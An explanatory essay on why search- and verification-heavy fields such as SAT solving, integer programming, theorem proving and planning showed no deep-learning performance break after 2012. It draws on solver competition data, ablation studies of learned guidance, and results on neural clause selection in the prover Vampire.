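# Why search- and verification-heavy fields did not see a deep learning break, and what that predicts

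## Which fields are meant, and did their performance curves change after 2012?

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large collections of examples. Around 2012 it overtook older methods in image and speech recognition, and machine translation followed a few years later. Error rates in all three fell fast. The usual landmark is the ImageNet contest of October 2012, in which programs sort photographs into categories. AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's team, got about 15 percent of the images wrong, while the other entrants got about 25 percent wrong. The vision researcher Yann LeCun gave these figures in an email that appears in Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013).

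Several older fields of computer science have no landmark of this kind, including Boolean satisfiability (SAT), integer programming, first-order theorem proving and automated planning. Programs in these fields search for an exact answer to a formally stated problem, and a second, simpler program can often check the answer. Chip designers use SAT solvers to look for bugs in circuits, and airlines use integer programming to schedule crews. The common account is that these fields kept improving at roughly their old pace while progress in vision and speech sped up sharply. The evidence for this is good for SAT but much weaker for the other three.

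### A SAT problem, solved and checked

A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Solvers read the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, and every clause has to hold at once. Here is a formula with four variables and four clauses, where ∨ stands for "or" and ¬ for "not":

- a ∨ b
- ¬b ∨ c
- ¬b ∨ ¬c
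- ¬a ∨ ¬d

Four variables allow only 16 assignments, so anyone could try them all. But 300 variables allow more assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe, and industrial formulas can have millions of variables.

Most leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Suppose a solver first guesses that d is true. The clause ¬a ∨ ¬d then forces a to be false, and a ∨ b forces b to be true. But then ¬b ∨ c forces c to be true while ¬b ∨ ¬c forces c to be false, which is a conflict.

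Plain backtracking would undo the guess, set d to false and continue, and might later try b as true and hit the same conflict. CDCL instead finds the cause of the conflict. The two clauses that clashed rule out a true b whatever value d has, so the solver adds a new clause, ¬b, which removes 8 of the 16 assignments. With b false, a must be true, d must be false, and c can take either value, so the solver has a solution after a single guess.

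A real solver's speed depends on choices this example leaves out, including which variable to guess next, which learned clauses to keep, and when to drop its current guesses and restart. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces many of the standard methods for making these choices to particular programs. The solver Grasp introduced CDCL in the 1990s. In 2001, Chaff added a faster way to work out forced values and a rule for guessing first the variables involved in recent conflicts.

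Checking a solution is easy, because the checker only has to confirm that the assignment makes every clause true. Checking a claim that no solution exists takes more work. Adding a fifth clause, ¬a ∨ d, to the example leaves no solution, because a must be true, which forces d to be both true and false. To prove this, the solver lists the clauses it learned in order, first ¬b and then a contradiction. The checker tests each line by assuming the opposite. If b were true, c would have to be true and ¬b ∨ ¬c would fail, so b must be false. Then a must be true, so d must be true and ¬a ∨ ¬d fails, which confirms the contradiction. The checker can ignore how the solver found the proof, including every guess it made.

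A certificate is a solution or proof that a separate program can check. The annual SAT Competition, the field's main contest, has required proofs since 2013. According to the competition's *Output Format*, entrants in the main track write their proof of unsatisfiability to a file, which goes to one of three checkers backed by formally verified software.

The field commonly uses two scores, the solve count and PAR-2. The solve count is the number of problems a solver finishes within the time limit. PAR-2 is the average running time, with each unsolved problem counted as twice the limit, so lower is better. If the limit is 5,000 seconds and a solver takes 100 seconds on one problem, 2,000 on another and fails on a third, its solve count is 2 and its PAR-2 is (100 + 2,000 + 10,000) / 3, or about 4,033 seconds. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists a 5,000-second limit and 300 to 600 problems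 for the main track, and it defines PAR-2 as a sum instead of an average, which ranks solvers in the same order.

### Integer programming, first-order proving and planning

Integer programming optimises a linear quantity, such as cost, under linear constraints when some variables have to be whole numbers. Solvers first drop the whole-number condition, solve the much easier problem that remains, and use the result as a bound. If the result includes 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3. It discards any branch whose bound is worse than the best whole-number answer found so far. Checking that a proposed answer meets the constraints is quick, but proving that no better answer exists requires this search.

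First-order logic adds statements about all objects or some object, such as "every even number has an even square". A first-order theorem prover takes the axioms and the negation of the conjecture and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction, a procedure called saturation. The number of derived clauses grows fast, so provers discard any clause that a more general one already covers. If the conjecture is false, the search may never end. *SAT in Saturation* (Kovács, 2026) reports practical gains in the prover Vampire from using a SAT solver for part of the work of discarding clauses.

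Automated planning looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, given a description of the world and the preconditions and effects of each available action. A checker only has to replay the sequence to verify it. Many planners guide the search by estimating the remaining distance to the goal, for instance by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never undo anything.

### What counts as a jump

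AI Impacts, a research project on the likely course of AI, gives a usable definition of a discontinuity in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It measures a discontinuity by how many years early a gain arrived. The size is g/r − t, where g is the gain since the last data point, r is the past rate of progress per year, and t is the number of years elapsed. In the project's example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the past rate, and it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and anything above that "large".

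By this measure AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years. AI Impacts tried the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and none showed a jump that large. The contest had only two earlier years of results, so there was barely a past trend to compare against. Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes ten years harder to reach in a field that already improves quickly, because each year of progress is larger. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts a 2007 jump in chess programs at a bit over five years, and the project's wider investigation found nothing above ten years in chess between 1984 and 2018. So a ten-year threshold would not separate image recognition from SAT. The size and causes of the steps are more informative.

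Adoption means that neural methods enter a field's leading systems, while a jump is a break in the field's performance curve. A SAT solver that uses a small neural network to choose its opening guesses might win the competition by three problems, which would be adoption without a jump. A curve can also jump for reasons unrelated to neural networks, as has happened in SAT solving.

### The view from 2013

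Katja Grace's survey covers six domains: SAT, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (including integer programming), and machine learning. She found that improvement tended to be incremental and "relatively smooth" on the scale of years. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

For SAT, Grace compared the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions, using 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests. The best time in the later contest averaged 65 percent of the best time two years before, a reduction of about 19 percent a year, though her summary gives a lower range of 5 to 15 percent a year depending on the type of problem. Problems that had taken over 100 seconds got 24 percent faster per year, against 9 percent for those that had taken less than one second. The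 overall improvement was 13 percent a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36 percent a year from 2009 to 2011, a difference Grace thinks is probably too big for the change of machines in 2011 to explain.

Most of the survey's data end before deep learning arrived, so it mainly establishes the old trend, against which a later break would show. Smooth progress before 2012 was also a poor guide to what came next. Grace found "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy across much of machine learning, though she noted faster recent progress on some vision tasks. She also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who in 2012 described vision and language software as tending to plateau well below human ability. Both fields were about to improve rapidly. A steady SAT curve up to 2011 is therefore weak evidence about whether SAT was due for a break. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*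 (2017) attaches "low confidence" to the 50 to 100 percent estimate and warns that nobody had updated its points for developments after 2013.

### Old solvers on one machine

Competition scores from different years are hard to compare because the organisers change the problems. The SAT Competition's 2025 main track, for example, had 400 problems, 184 of them new submissions. To see a trend, someone has to run solvers from different years on the same problems and computers.

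Biere and colleagues collected the source code or binaries of most competition winners since 2002, along with the winner of a 1992 contest and historically important programs such as Grasp. They patched the code to compile today and fixed bugs, some of which had made old solvers give wrong answers. They then gave every solver 5,000 seconds per problem on the same 2016 hardware, so that differences between solvers would come from software alone. The tests used six sets of competition problems, from 2002, 2011 and 2019 to 2022.

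*30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) later added more problem sets, including an "anniversary" collection of 5,355 problems. On the 400 problems of 2022, Grasp solves 7, Chaff 47, the 2008 winner MiniSat 190, and the 2021 winner Kissat-MAB 284. The table shows how many problems each year's winner from 2012 to 2022 solves on four of the sets. The counts for the 2011 and 2020 problems are from *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023).

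| Winner of | Solver family | 2011 set (300) | 2020 set (400) | 2022 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Glucose | 213 | 139 | 201 | 3,199 |
| 2013 | Lingeling | 201 | 147 | 202 | 3,347 |
| 2014 | Lingeling | 203 | 162 | 205 | 3,470 |
| 2015 | abcdSAT | 219 | 150 | 222 | 3,354 |
| 2016 | MapleSAT | 217 | 179 | 237 | 3,570 |
| 2017 | MapleSAT | 236 | 181 | 237 | 3,636 |
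| 2018 | MapleSAT | 231 | 191 | 237 | 3,640 |
| 2019 | MapleSAT | 235 | 206 | 245 | 3,703 |
| 2020 | Kissat | 242 | 248 | 276 | 3,886 |
| 2021 | Kissat | 245 | 271 | 284 | 3,953 |
| 2022 | Kissat | 249 | 277 | 281 | 3,930 |

Performance did not jump in 2012, 2013 or the years just after. The one step that stands out is from 2019 to 2020, when the winner's count on the 2022 problems rose from 245 to 276. Between 2012 and 2019 the winners had gained 44 problems on that set, about 6.3 a year, so a gain of 31 is nearly five years of progress in one year. The AI Impacts formula counts this as a discontinuity of about four years. The same calculation gives a little over three years on the 2020 problems, one and a half on the anniversary set and about one on the 2011 problems. On the 100 problems of 2002, the 2019 and 2020 winners both solved 80.

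The date of this step is slightly uncertain. CaDiCaL, a solver by Biere that entered in 2019 and did not win, already solves 266 of the 2022 problems. Most of the gain would come a year earlier if we tracked the best available solver instead of the winner.

Its causes are also well understood, at least in outline, and none is a neural network. Biere and colleagues credit a combination of three techniques. Local search starts from a complete assignment and flips variables to repair unsatisfied clauses. Rephasing resets the solver's stored preferences for setting each variable to true or false. Bounded variable elimination removes a variable by merging the clauses that mention it, provided the formula does not grow.

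The larger jump in 2023 probably came mostly from that year's problem set. The new winner solved 285 of the 2023 problems and the 2022 winner solved 232, a gap equal to about seven years of progress at the previous decade's pace. But on the 2022 problems, the 2023 winner solves 272 and the 2022 winner 281. The 2023 winner's special strength was a technique that introduces new variables to shorten repetitive formulas, and the 2023 set contained many hard combinatorial puzzles that it helps solve. Teams have to submit problems of their own to enter, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several teams submitted problems suited to their new methods.

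SAT's larger steps came well before 2012. On the 2022 problems, the best winner up to 2004 solves 77 and the 2005 winner solves 148. The 2005 winner combined the solver MiniSat with a program that simplifies the formula first, and the SAT Museum group links one of the major jumps to the arrival of such preprocessing. Much of the gain seems to come from MiniSat itself, since its 2005 version solves 135 of the same problems without the simplifier.

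The museum group's list of what each winner contributed from 1992 to 2023 includes no neural networks. The closest thing is the 2021 winner's multi-armed bandit, a simple statistical method that chooses between two hand-written rules for picking variables by shifting effort towards whichever has worked better so far. Kissat then won all three main-track categories in 2024, and University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* notes that even the runners-up descended from earlier versions of it. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 main-track winner was satsuma-iter+kissat, which pairs Kissat with a tool that exploits symmetries in the formula. It solved 276 problems, but this cannot be compared with the 276 in the table because the problems differ. AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers now compete in separate sub-tracks and cannot take the regular prizes, so the main list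 of winners would not show it if language models had begun to write strong solvers.

### A dispute about how much SAT solving has improved

Biere's group built the museum partly to settle an argument. They quote the opposing claim, that there has been "no major performance breakthrough" in SAT solving "in close to two decades", and name two proponents: Karem Sakallah, at a Simons Institute seminar in 2023, and João Marques-Silva, in an invited talk at a SAT workshop in 2019. Sakallah and Marques-Silva wrote the paper that introduced Grasp, and with it CDCL.

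Biere's group replies with the performance curves. Recent solvers beat old ones fairly consistently on every benchmark set, and the group concludes that its results "disprove" the view that there was no major progress in the last 20 years. It concedes that yearly gains are mostly slow, with a performance jump every three to five years.

All four authors have a stake in the results, since they either enter the competition or have helped to run it, and they list this as the main threat to validity. Tuning may also distort the comparison, because developers test new ideas on past competition problems, and the 2022 winner had very likely been tuned on the 2021 set. Laurent Simon, co-developer of Glucose, suggested that the way recent competitions select problems might favour recent solvers. The group responds with results on the 2011 set, which other organisers chose and on which the solvers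 rank in the same order. This is a decent answer on selection but a weaker one on tuning, since developers had years to tune newer solvers on the 2011 problems too. The 2022 set is stronger evidence against tuning, because none of the winners up to 2022 had been developed on it, and the counts still climb from 201 to 281 over the decade.

Progress has been less even outside the competition. Biere and colleagues report a 2021 study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva that tested the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 on MaxSAT, where a program calls a SAT solver many times to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The new solvers were no better than MiniSat except on two families of problems. But CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin on another task that calls the solver repeatedly, finding the variables that take the same value in every solution. Some of the progress is evidently specific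 to single long runs on competition-style formulas.

So the solve counts show that SAT solving did not stand still. They are weaker evidence against the claim as Sakallah and Marques-Silva phrased it, because their claim is about a "breakthrough". On the 2022 problems, the number solved by the winners rose from 47 to 190 between 2001 and 2008, then to 281 by 2022, a smaller gain over twice as many years. Solve counts understate gains on the hardest problems, so the slowdown may be partly an artefact, but nothing in the later period looks like the arrival of CDCL. The disagreement hardly matters for the comparison with deep learning, because neither side thinks that progress sped up sharply around 2012.

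### Thinner evidence elsewhere

Grace's data on integer programming come from slides by Robert Bixby, a founder of the companies behind the two rival solvers tested, CPLEX and Gurobi. The CPLEX test ran successive versions released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real-world problems, and the Gurobi test covered the first three versions, up to April 2010. Speed roughly doubled every year, much faster than in SAT, although some versions brought more than five times as much improvement as others. Grace cautions that integer programming drew attention because it had improved so much, so it is a favorable example. Like the SAT data in her survey, these figures stop before 2012, so we can't tell from them whether the trend continued.

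Neither Grace's survey nor the SAT Museum includes a performance curve for first-order proving or planning. Both fields hold competitions, but as in SAT, the problems and machines change between years, so a comparable curve would require a similar rerun of old winners. The claim that these two fields had no jump in performance is therefore less well supported, and for now the argument that search-heavy fields missed the deep learning break rests mostly on SAT.

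## Does cheap, exact checking favour fast search over learned guidance?

A wrong guess slows a SAT solver down but cannot make its final answer wrong. So a crude rule that chooses a million times a second can compete with a careful one that chooses ten thousand times a second. In image recognition, proposing labels faster would not have helped, because no program in 2012 could check whether "leopard" was the right label for a photograph.

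This suggests one reason why SAT solving saw no jump from deep learning. With exact checking, a solver benefits from taking more steps per second, and neural networks are slow compared with the rules they would replace. But exact checking also means that a bad network can waste time but can't make the solver accept a wrong answer. Whether a network helps depends on how long each search step takes, how long the network takes to give advice, and how much search that advice saves.

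### The break-even condition

Suppose a solver without guidance needs N steps, each taking time c, so it finishes in Nc. A guided solver needs only M steps, but it calls a model once every k steps, and each call takes time g. It makes M/k calls, so its total time is Mc + (M/k)g, or Mc(1 + g/(kc)). This is less than Nc only if

N/M > 1 + g/(kc).

The left side is the factor by which the advice cuts the number of steps. Suppose, with made-up but plausible figures, that a step takes 1 microsecond and a call to the model takes 100 microseconds. If the solver calls the model at every step (k = 1), the right side is 101. An unguided search of a million steps takes one second, and the guided solver must finish in fewer than about 9,900 steps to beat it. If the solver calls the model only every 1,000 steps, the right side is 1.1, and guidance makes the search faster if it saves a little over 9 percent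 of the steps.

Guidance could make up for a factor of 101 because search trees grow exponentially. If each good choice halves the remaining search, seven good choices where the fast rule would have chosen badly shrink the search by a factor of 128. Raising k, so that the solver uses guidance less often, lowers the reduction in search that guidance must achieve but usually makes the guidance less useful. After 1,000 steps the solver has learned new clauses and is working in a different part of the problem, so old guidance may no longer apply.

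At the extreme, a network gives advice only once, before the search starts. A one-second call adds 0.02 percent to a 5,000-second run, so almost any reduction in search time would make up for it.

The formula assumes that steps take the same time with and without guidance and that everything runs on one processor. A graphics processor can lower g, but the solver then has to move data to and from it.

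### Networks that gave no useful advice

The speed of learned guidance matters only if the guidance saves search steps. In two careful comparisons on graph problems, much of the learned guidance saved none.

*What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (Böther, Kißig and colleagues, 2022) examines an influential 2018 method by Li, Chen and Koltun for the maximum independent set problem. The problem is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph such that no two share an edge. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, gives each vertex a probability of belonging to the set. The search adds the most probable vertex, excludes its neighbours and repeats until the next most probable vertex is one it has already excluded. It then puts the partial solution in a queue and later takes one from the queue to extend.

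The method also uses two techniques from KaMIS, a classical solver for this problem. Reduction rules shrink the graph without losing the best solution, and local search improves a solution through small changes. Böther's team ran the original code, wrote its own version from scratch and switched the components on and off. One test used 500 graphs of 1,209 to 1,347 vertices, derived from hard SAT problems, with a 30-second limit.

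With the network but without the KaMIS techniques, the original code found no solution on any of the 500 graphs, and the new version found solutions on two. With reduction and local search switched on, the new version solved all 500 and found sets averaging 426.25 vertices. Replacing the network's output with random numbers, in a configuration that also managed the queue better, gave an average of 426.48. Without the classical techniques, the network's output seemed slightly better than random numbers on small graphs, but nobody would use the method that way. KaMIS alone found solutions of about the same quality in less time.

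The same study contains a counterexample, Learning What to Defer, a solver by Ahn, Seo and Shin. Its network is trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a score as the reward. When Böther and colleagues replaced the network's output with random numbers, the solver's solutions became noticeably worse. On a standard set of benchmark graphs, it took 4 seconds on average to reach its best solution, against 121 seconds for KaMIS, and its solutions were close to optimal on all but one dataset. It used no reduction or local search. One call to the network can settle many vertices, so the time each call takes is spread over many decisions.

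Nath and Kuhnle (2024) ran a similar test in *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut*. The task is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that the total weight of the edges between them is as large as possible. They trained each learned method on 4,000 random graphs and tested it on graphs of 70 to 2,000 vertices. The classical baselines were deliberately simple. Reversible greedy starts from a random division and repeatedly moves the vertex that most increases the total weight, until no move increases it. Tabu search works the same way, except that it can accept a worse division and cannot move a vertex back for a set number of steps.

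Tabu search beat every learned method except ANYCSP. Reversible greedy beat several learned methods on some types of graph. On one set of 800-vertex graphs, reversible greedy reached 95.1 percent of the best known value, compared with 93.0 percent for GFlow-CombOpt, a learned method from 2023, and 99.2 percent for tabu search.

The benchmark also included ECO-DQN, a widely cited method whose network receives seven hand-made features for each vertex. Tabu search uses two of these: the gain from moving the vertex and the time since it last moved. When Nath and Kuhnle kept only these two and replaced the network with linear regression, performance stayed the same or improved. Several learned methods trained on grid-like graphs also fell below 25 percent of the best value on other types of graph.

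Most methods in this benchmark got the same number of steps, 50 runs of two steps per vertex, however long each step took. The learned methods therefore lost even when the time spent computing their advice did not count against them. In terms of the formula, N/M was no better than 1 compared with tabu search, so even a network that took no time to run would not have helped. The networks had mostly learned to do what a good simple rule already does, or something worse.

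ANYCSP did better, with 99.5 to 100 percent of the best known value on almost every set. Like Learning What to Defer, it uses reinforcement learning and can change many variables at once. RUN-CSP can also change many variables at once, but it did worse than tabu search on every set. ANYCSP used the most memory and was the slowest method tested, about ten times slower than the classical methods. It is unclear how much tabu search would gain from running as long, since Nath and Kuhnle found that results had stopped improving within the steps they allowed.

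These tests required solvers to find good solutions, but not to prove that no better ones exist. They also covered only particular networks, many from before 2022. They show that some celebrated results came from the classical parts of the system, which is a reason to ask for a random-number control in any similar claim.

### Dearer steps in integer programming, rarer advice in SAT

Learned guidance suits integer programming better because the solver has to solve a linear program at each branch, which can take milliseconds or longer. If that takes 10 milliseconds and running a network takes 1 millisecond, again as an illustration, consulting the network at every branch saves time once its advice removes about a tenth of the branches.

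A network can also learn from a good existing rule called strong branching, which tries out many possible splits, solves linear programs for each and picks the split that tightens the bound most. Strong branching produces small search trees but takes too long to use everywhere. Gasse and colleagues (2019) trained a graph neural network to imitate its choices in a fraction of the time, and on several families of synthetic problems their network beat the default rule of the academic solver SCIP.

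Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that the advantage disappeared without a graphics processor, because g is larger on an ordinary processor. They responded by running the large network once at the start and a much smaller one at each branch. Nair and colleagues (2021) divided the work differently, using one network to propose values for the variables and another to guide the branching, according to Böther and colleagues.

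This is evidence that learned advice can beat hand-written branching rules given the same running time. It comes mostly from training and testing on similar problems, such as many auctions of the same type. An airline that solves nearly the same scheduling problem every night could therefore benefit, but the evidence is weaker for general-purpose solvers, which have to handle many different kinds of problems.

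CDCL is closer to the unfavourable end. Its decisions take little compute, and the rule from Chaff that prefers variables in recent conflicts takes very little to maintain. A network called at every decision would face something like the factor of 101, so researchers have tried using networks less often. Selsam and Bjørner (2019) trained a network to predict which variables a proof of unsatisfiability would involve. Their solver used the prediction to reset its variable scores from time to time and relied on the fast rule in between. NeuroBack, by Wang and colleagues (2024), calls its network only once, before the search, to suggest starting values for variables. Both groups reported that their modified solvers finished more problems than the originals.

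These gains have been too small to show in the competition record up to 2023. A learned method that does well against an old baseline can also do poorly against a better one. Nath and Kuhnle describe how RLSAT, a learned local search for SAT, matched the classical program WalkSAT in its first tests. Later researchers found that WalkSAT won easily on harder problems.

Hand-designed methods can also do one-off work before the search. Anders, Codel and Heule describe one for satsuma, the symmetry tool that the 2026 competition winner pairs with Kissat (in Ignatiev and Szeider, eds., 2026, *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*). Running it before CaDiCaL improved PAR-2 by 22 percent on the 2025 competition problems and by 12 percent on the anniversary collection. A network run once per problem to guide the search has to be judged against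 preprocessing like this.

### Learned clause selection in first-order provers

First-order theorem proving has produced the best recent evidence for learned guidance. A saturation prover keeps a pool of derived but unprocessed clauses. It repeatedly takes one, combines it with the clauses it has already processed and adds the results to the pool. The choice matters a great deal, because each poor choice adds more useless clauses. Provers have traditionally mixed two simple rules, taking the oldest clause or the shortest.

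The steps also take more computation than in SAT. Kovács, in the volume edited by Ignatiev and Szeider, notes that a single run commonly makes millions of checks for whether one clause covers another. Each check is an NP-complete problem in first-order logic, while SAT solvers have fast methods for theirs. Even so, the prover Vampire can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds, according to *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025), which describes a network designed to run fast enough for this.

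The design keeps g small. A graph neural network runs once on the whole preprocessed problem and produces a list of numbers for each input clause and each symbol. When Vampire derives a new clause, two much smaller networks combine the numbers already computed for its parents and for its terms, and a final small network turns the result into a score. The score does not depend on what else is in the pool. The complete model has about 250,000 weights and takes up about one megabyte.

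Vampire first attempts thousands of problems and records, for each proof it finds, which clauses were waiting at each choice and which of them ended up in the proof. Training then adjusts the network so that those clauses score better than the others. Vampire tries the problems again with the improved network, solves more of them and records new training data.

Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, repeated this loop 25 times on each of four collections of problems. One is TPTP, the field's standard library. The other three contain statements exported from the proof assistants Mizar, Isabelle and Coq, which are programs that check proofs written by people. Every run had a limit of 32 billion processor instructions, about 12 seconds, including the network's own computation.

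| Collection | Problems tested | Solved without network | Solved with network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP | 15,500 (also used for training) | 8,511 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar | 5,000 (held out) | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle | 5,000 (held out) | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| Coq | 5,000 (held out) | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

The TPTP gain is on problems the network trained on, but earlier work by the same group found a 20 percent gain on held-out TPTP problems. These gains are large for a single change to a mature prover, and they show that networks are not always too slow to help inside a fast search.

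Another experiment tested whether learned guidance could replace an established search technique. Modern provers use orderings on terms to restrict which inferences they make, which helps stop the pool from filling up. When Chvalovský and colleagues removed these restrictions, the share of TPTP that Vampire solved fell from 55.3 to 40.4 percent. Adding a trained network raised the unrestricted version to 61.3 percent and the standard version to 70.3 percent. The network could therefore make up for the loss of a technique that took years to develop, but the prover did best with both.

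A network trained on one problem collection usually did worse on the others than Vampire did with no network. The only exception was a network trained on TPTP that helped on Mizar problems, but TPTP contains 1,840 problems exported from Mizar. When the researchers removed those and retrained, the advantage soon disappeared. They suspect that the networks mostly adapt to how each collection encodes its problems and learn less about proving in general. A single network trained on all four collections for 17 days did nearly as well as the four networks trained on single collections, so one network can hold most of what the four learned separately.

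The gain also shrinks as the rest of the prover gets stronger. In practice, a prover runs a schedule of strategies that solve different problems. Training a separate network for each of five complementary strategies improved them by 24 percent on average, but together the five solved only 13.9 percent more problems. After a 20-day computer search for new strategies, with and without networks, the best schedule drawn from both kinds covered 4.1 percent more of TPTP than the best schedule without networks. At the 12-second mark, the advantage was 12.2 percent.

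Learned guidance helps more when users want an answer within seconds, as they do when calling a prover from inside a proof assistant. Given half an hour, a varied set of hand-written strategies solves most of the problems that the networks can solve.

### The July 2026 competition

On 27 July 2026, Vampire won every theorem-proving category of the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC), the annual contest for automatic theorem provers. FORSYTE, the Vienna research group that helps to develop Vampire, announced the result in *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026). Sutcliffe (2026), *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, lists Vampire 5.0.1 as the new version, alongside two older versions that the organisers entered as past winners.

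Vampire 5.0.1 used learned clause selection. According to CASC's *Entrants' System Descriptions* (2026), Vampire's developers prepared several guiding networks trained on TPTP and built the software to run them into the entry. They checked that the networks beat the baseline on a held-out part of the library. The leading first-order prover therefore includes a neural method, which is adoption in the sense used here.

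It is much harder to call this result a jump. Vampire 5.0 had already won the first-order, higher-order and equality divisions in 2025, and its description mentions no networks, so winning again is little evidence of what the networks added. Version 5.0.1 also contained many other changes, so even comparing the two versions' solve counts would not show how much the networks contributed.

The competition's format allows a rough estimate of how much the networks contribute. The machines had eight-core processors, and in a log from TPTP (2026) Vampire runs on seven cores with a limit of 180 seconds. That is 1,260 core-seconds, about a hundred times the 12 seconds at which networks gave a 12.2 percent gain, and much closer to the long schedules for which the gain was 4.1 percent. Sutcliffe adds that the selection favours problems new to TPTP until they make up half of each category, and the networks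 cannot have trained on those. A contribution of a few percent therefore seems more likely than the 25 to 100 percent of the single-strategy tests, though this is an inference from the study, not a competition result.

Other entrants use learning only once per problem, which takes almost no compute. An independent researcher has revived Prover9, an older prover, and its 2026 edition uses a small decision tree to choose and order strategies based on features such as the number of clauses. In the developer's tests, it solves about a third more problems than the 2009 version, although running many strategies on several cores and selecting relevant axioms also contributed.

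### Learning before the search starts

The time a network takes to give advice explains much of this pattern. Networks have done worst where search steps are fast and calls to the network are frequent, as in CDCL. They have done better where steps are slow, where one call settles many decisions, or where engineers have worked hard to make each call fast. Chess engines now use small networks while searching millions of positions, so even a very fast search can use learned guidance.

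The explanation covers only run-time learning, which uses a model while the solver works on a problem. In design-time learning, the model writes or tunes the solver's code beforehand. The finished solver makes no calls to the model, so g is zero and any reduction in steps is a net gain. Fast, exact checking helps here, because a program can score a proposed change by running the new solver and counting the problems it solves. If fast checking fully explained why these fields saw no deep learning break, design-time learning should have flourished in them.

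Quick, exact checking did favour fast search, to a limited extent. The developers of the prover E tested about 1,615 strategies and built 420 of them into the program, and E's automatic mode assembles its schedules from the results. Chvalovský and colleagues spent about a day on a simple search over more than 80 options of another prover, Vampire, and found a better single strategy. Without a neural network, it solved 9,265 TPTP problems, 8 percent more than the default's 8,574. Adding a network to the tuned strategy raised the total to 11,264.

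But this kind of tuning can only choose among options people have already written. It could not have invented clause learning or Chaff's method for finding forced values. Between 2012 and 2022, the ideas behind the best SAT solvers still came from human researchers, and the computation needed to call a neural network does not explain why they had to come from people.

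## Were there too few realistic problems to learn from?

Learned guidance needs problems to train on, and image recognition had plenty. The ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Features such as edges, fur and wheels recur across them, so what a network learns from one photograph helps with others. The organisers drew the test photographs from the same sources as the training ones.

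Solver problems come in small, unrelated families. One SAT formula may describe a multiplier circuit and the next a school timetable, with only the file format in common. Even the anniversary collection, which covers about two decades of competition problems, has only a few thousand formulas. If a shortage of similar problems held these fields back, a team with thousands of them should see large gains. One integer programming team had that many for several applications, and its gains ranged from nothing to a hundredfold speedup.

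### What the standard problem sets contain

The SAT Competition gets many of its problems from its own entrants. Under the "bring your own benchmarks" rule, each main-track team must submit 20 problems that no earlier competition has used. At least 10 must be of medium difficulty, meaning that MiniSat can't solve them within a minute but the team's own solver can within an hour.

Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, break down that year's 400 main-track problems by origin:

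| Origin | Problems | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New submissions | 184 | 73 | 89 | 22 |
| Older submissions, not used before | 116 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Anniversary collection | 100 | 58 | 42 | 0 |

The organisers used at most 20 problems from any participant. Two years earlier, the SAT Competition had relied even more on fresh problems: 306 of its 400 were new submissions. Biere's slides for a 2024 talk say the batches had no more than 14 problems from the same group.

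This variety suits a contest for general-purpose solvers, and fresh problems make it harder to tune a solver to the test. But many test problems then fall outside the training distribution of a network trained on past competitions. A network that solved every problem in one participant's family could add at most 20 to the solve count, and the next year's entrants might not submit similar problems.

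Other contests also limit the number of similar problems. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition covers a generalisation of SAT in which constraints apply to weighted sums of true/false variables. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* explains how the French laboratory that runs the contest chose the problems for 2026. The laboratory grouped similar problems into domains, drew 10 or 15 at random from each, and allowed no submitter more than 5 percent of the total. The pools for the two main tracks were fairly large, at 20,906 and 15,268 problems, but 35.5 percent of the first and 15.4 percent of the second were easy, meaning that every solver in a small representative group solved them within a minute.

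MIPLIB is the standard library of integer programming problems. For its sixth edition, *MIPLIB 2017*, a committee cut 5,721 candidate problems to a collection of 1,065 and a benchmark set of 240. The committee grouped candidates that shared a model and kept at most five from each group. Of the 165 problems in the drayage (short-distance haulage) group, five entered the collection and two entered the benchmark set. This limit is sensible for comparing solvers, but it removes the near-duplicates that a network would train on.

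Many more realistic problems exist than these libraries contain. Between 2014 and 2016, users solved more than a million integer programs on NEOS, a free public server. The researchers who prepared the NEOS contribution to MIPLIB started from 14,571 problems that had taken over five minutes, and they submitted 710. Airlines and chip designers solve their own problems in private. Researchers lacked a public stock of similar problems with known answers, though a single company might well have one for its own application.

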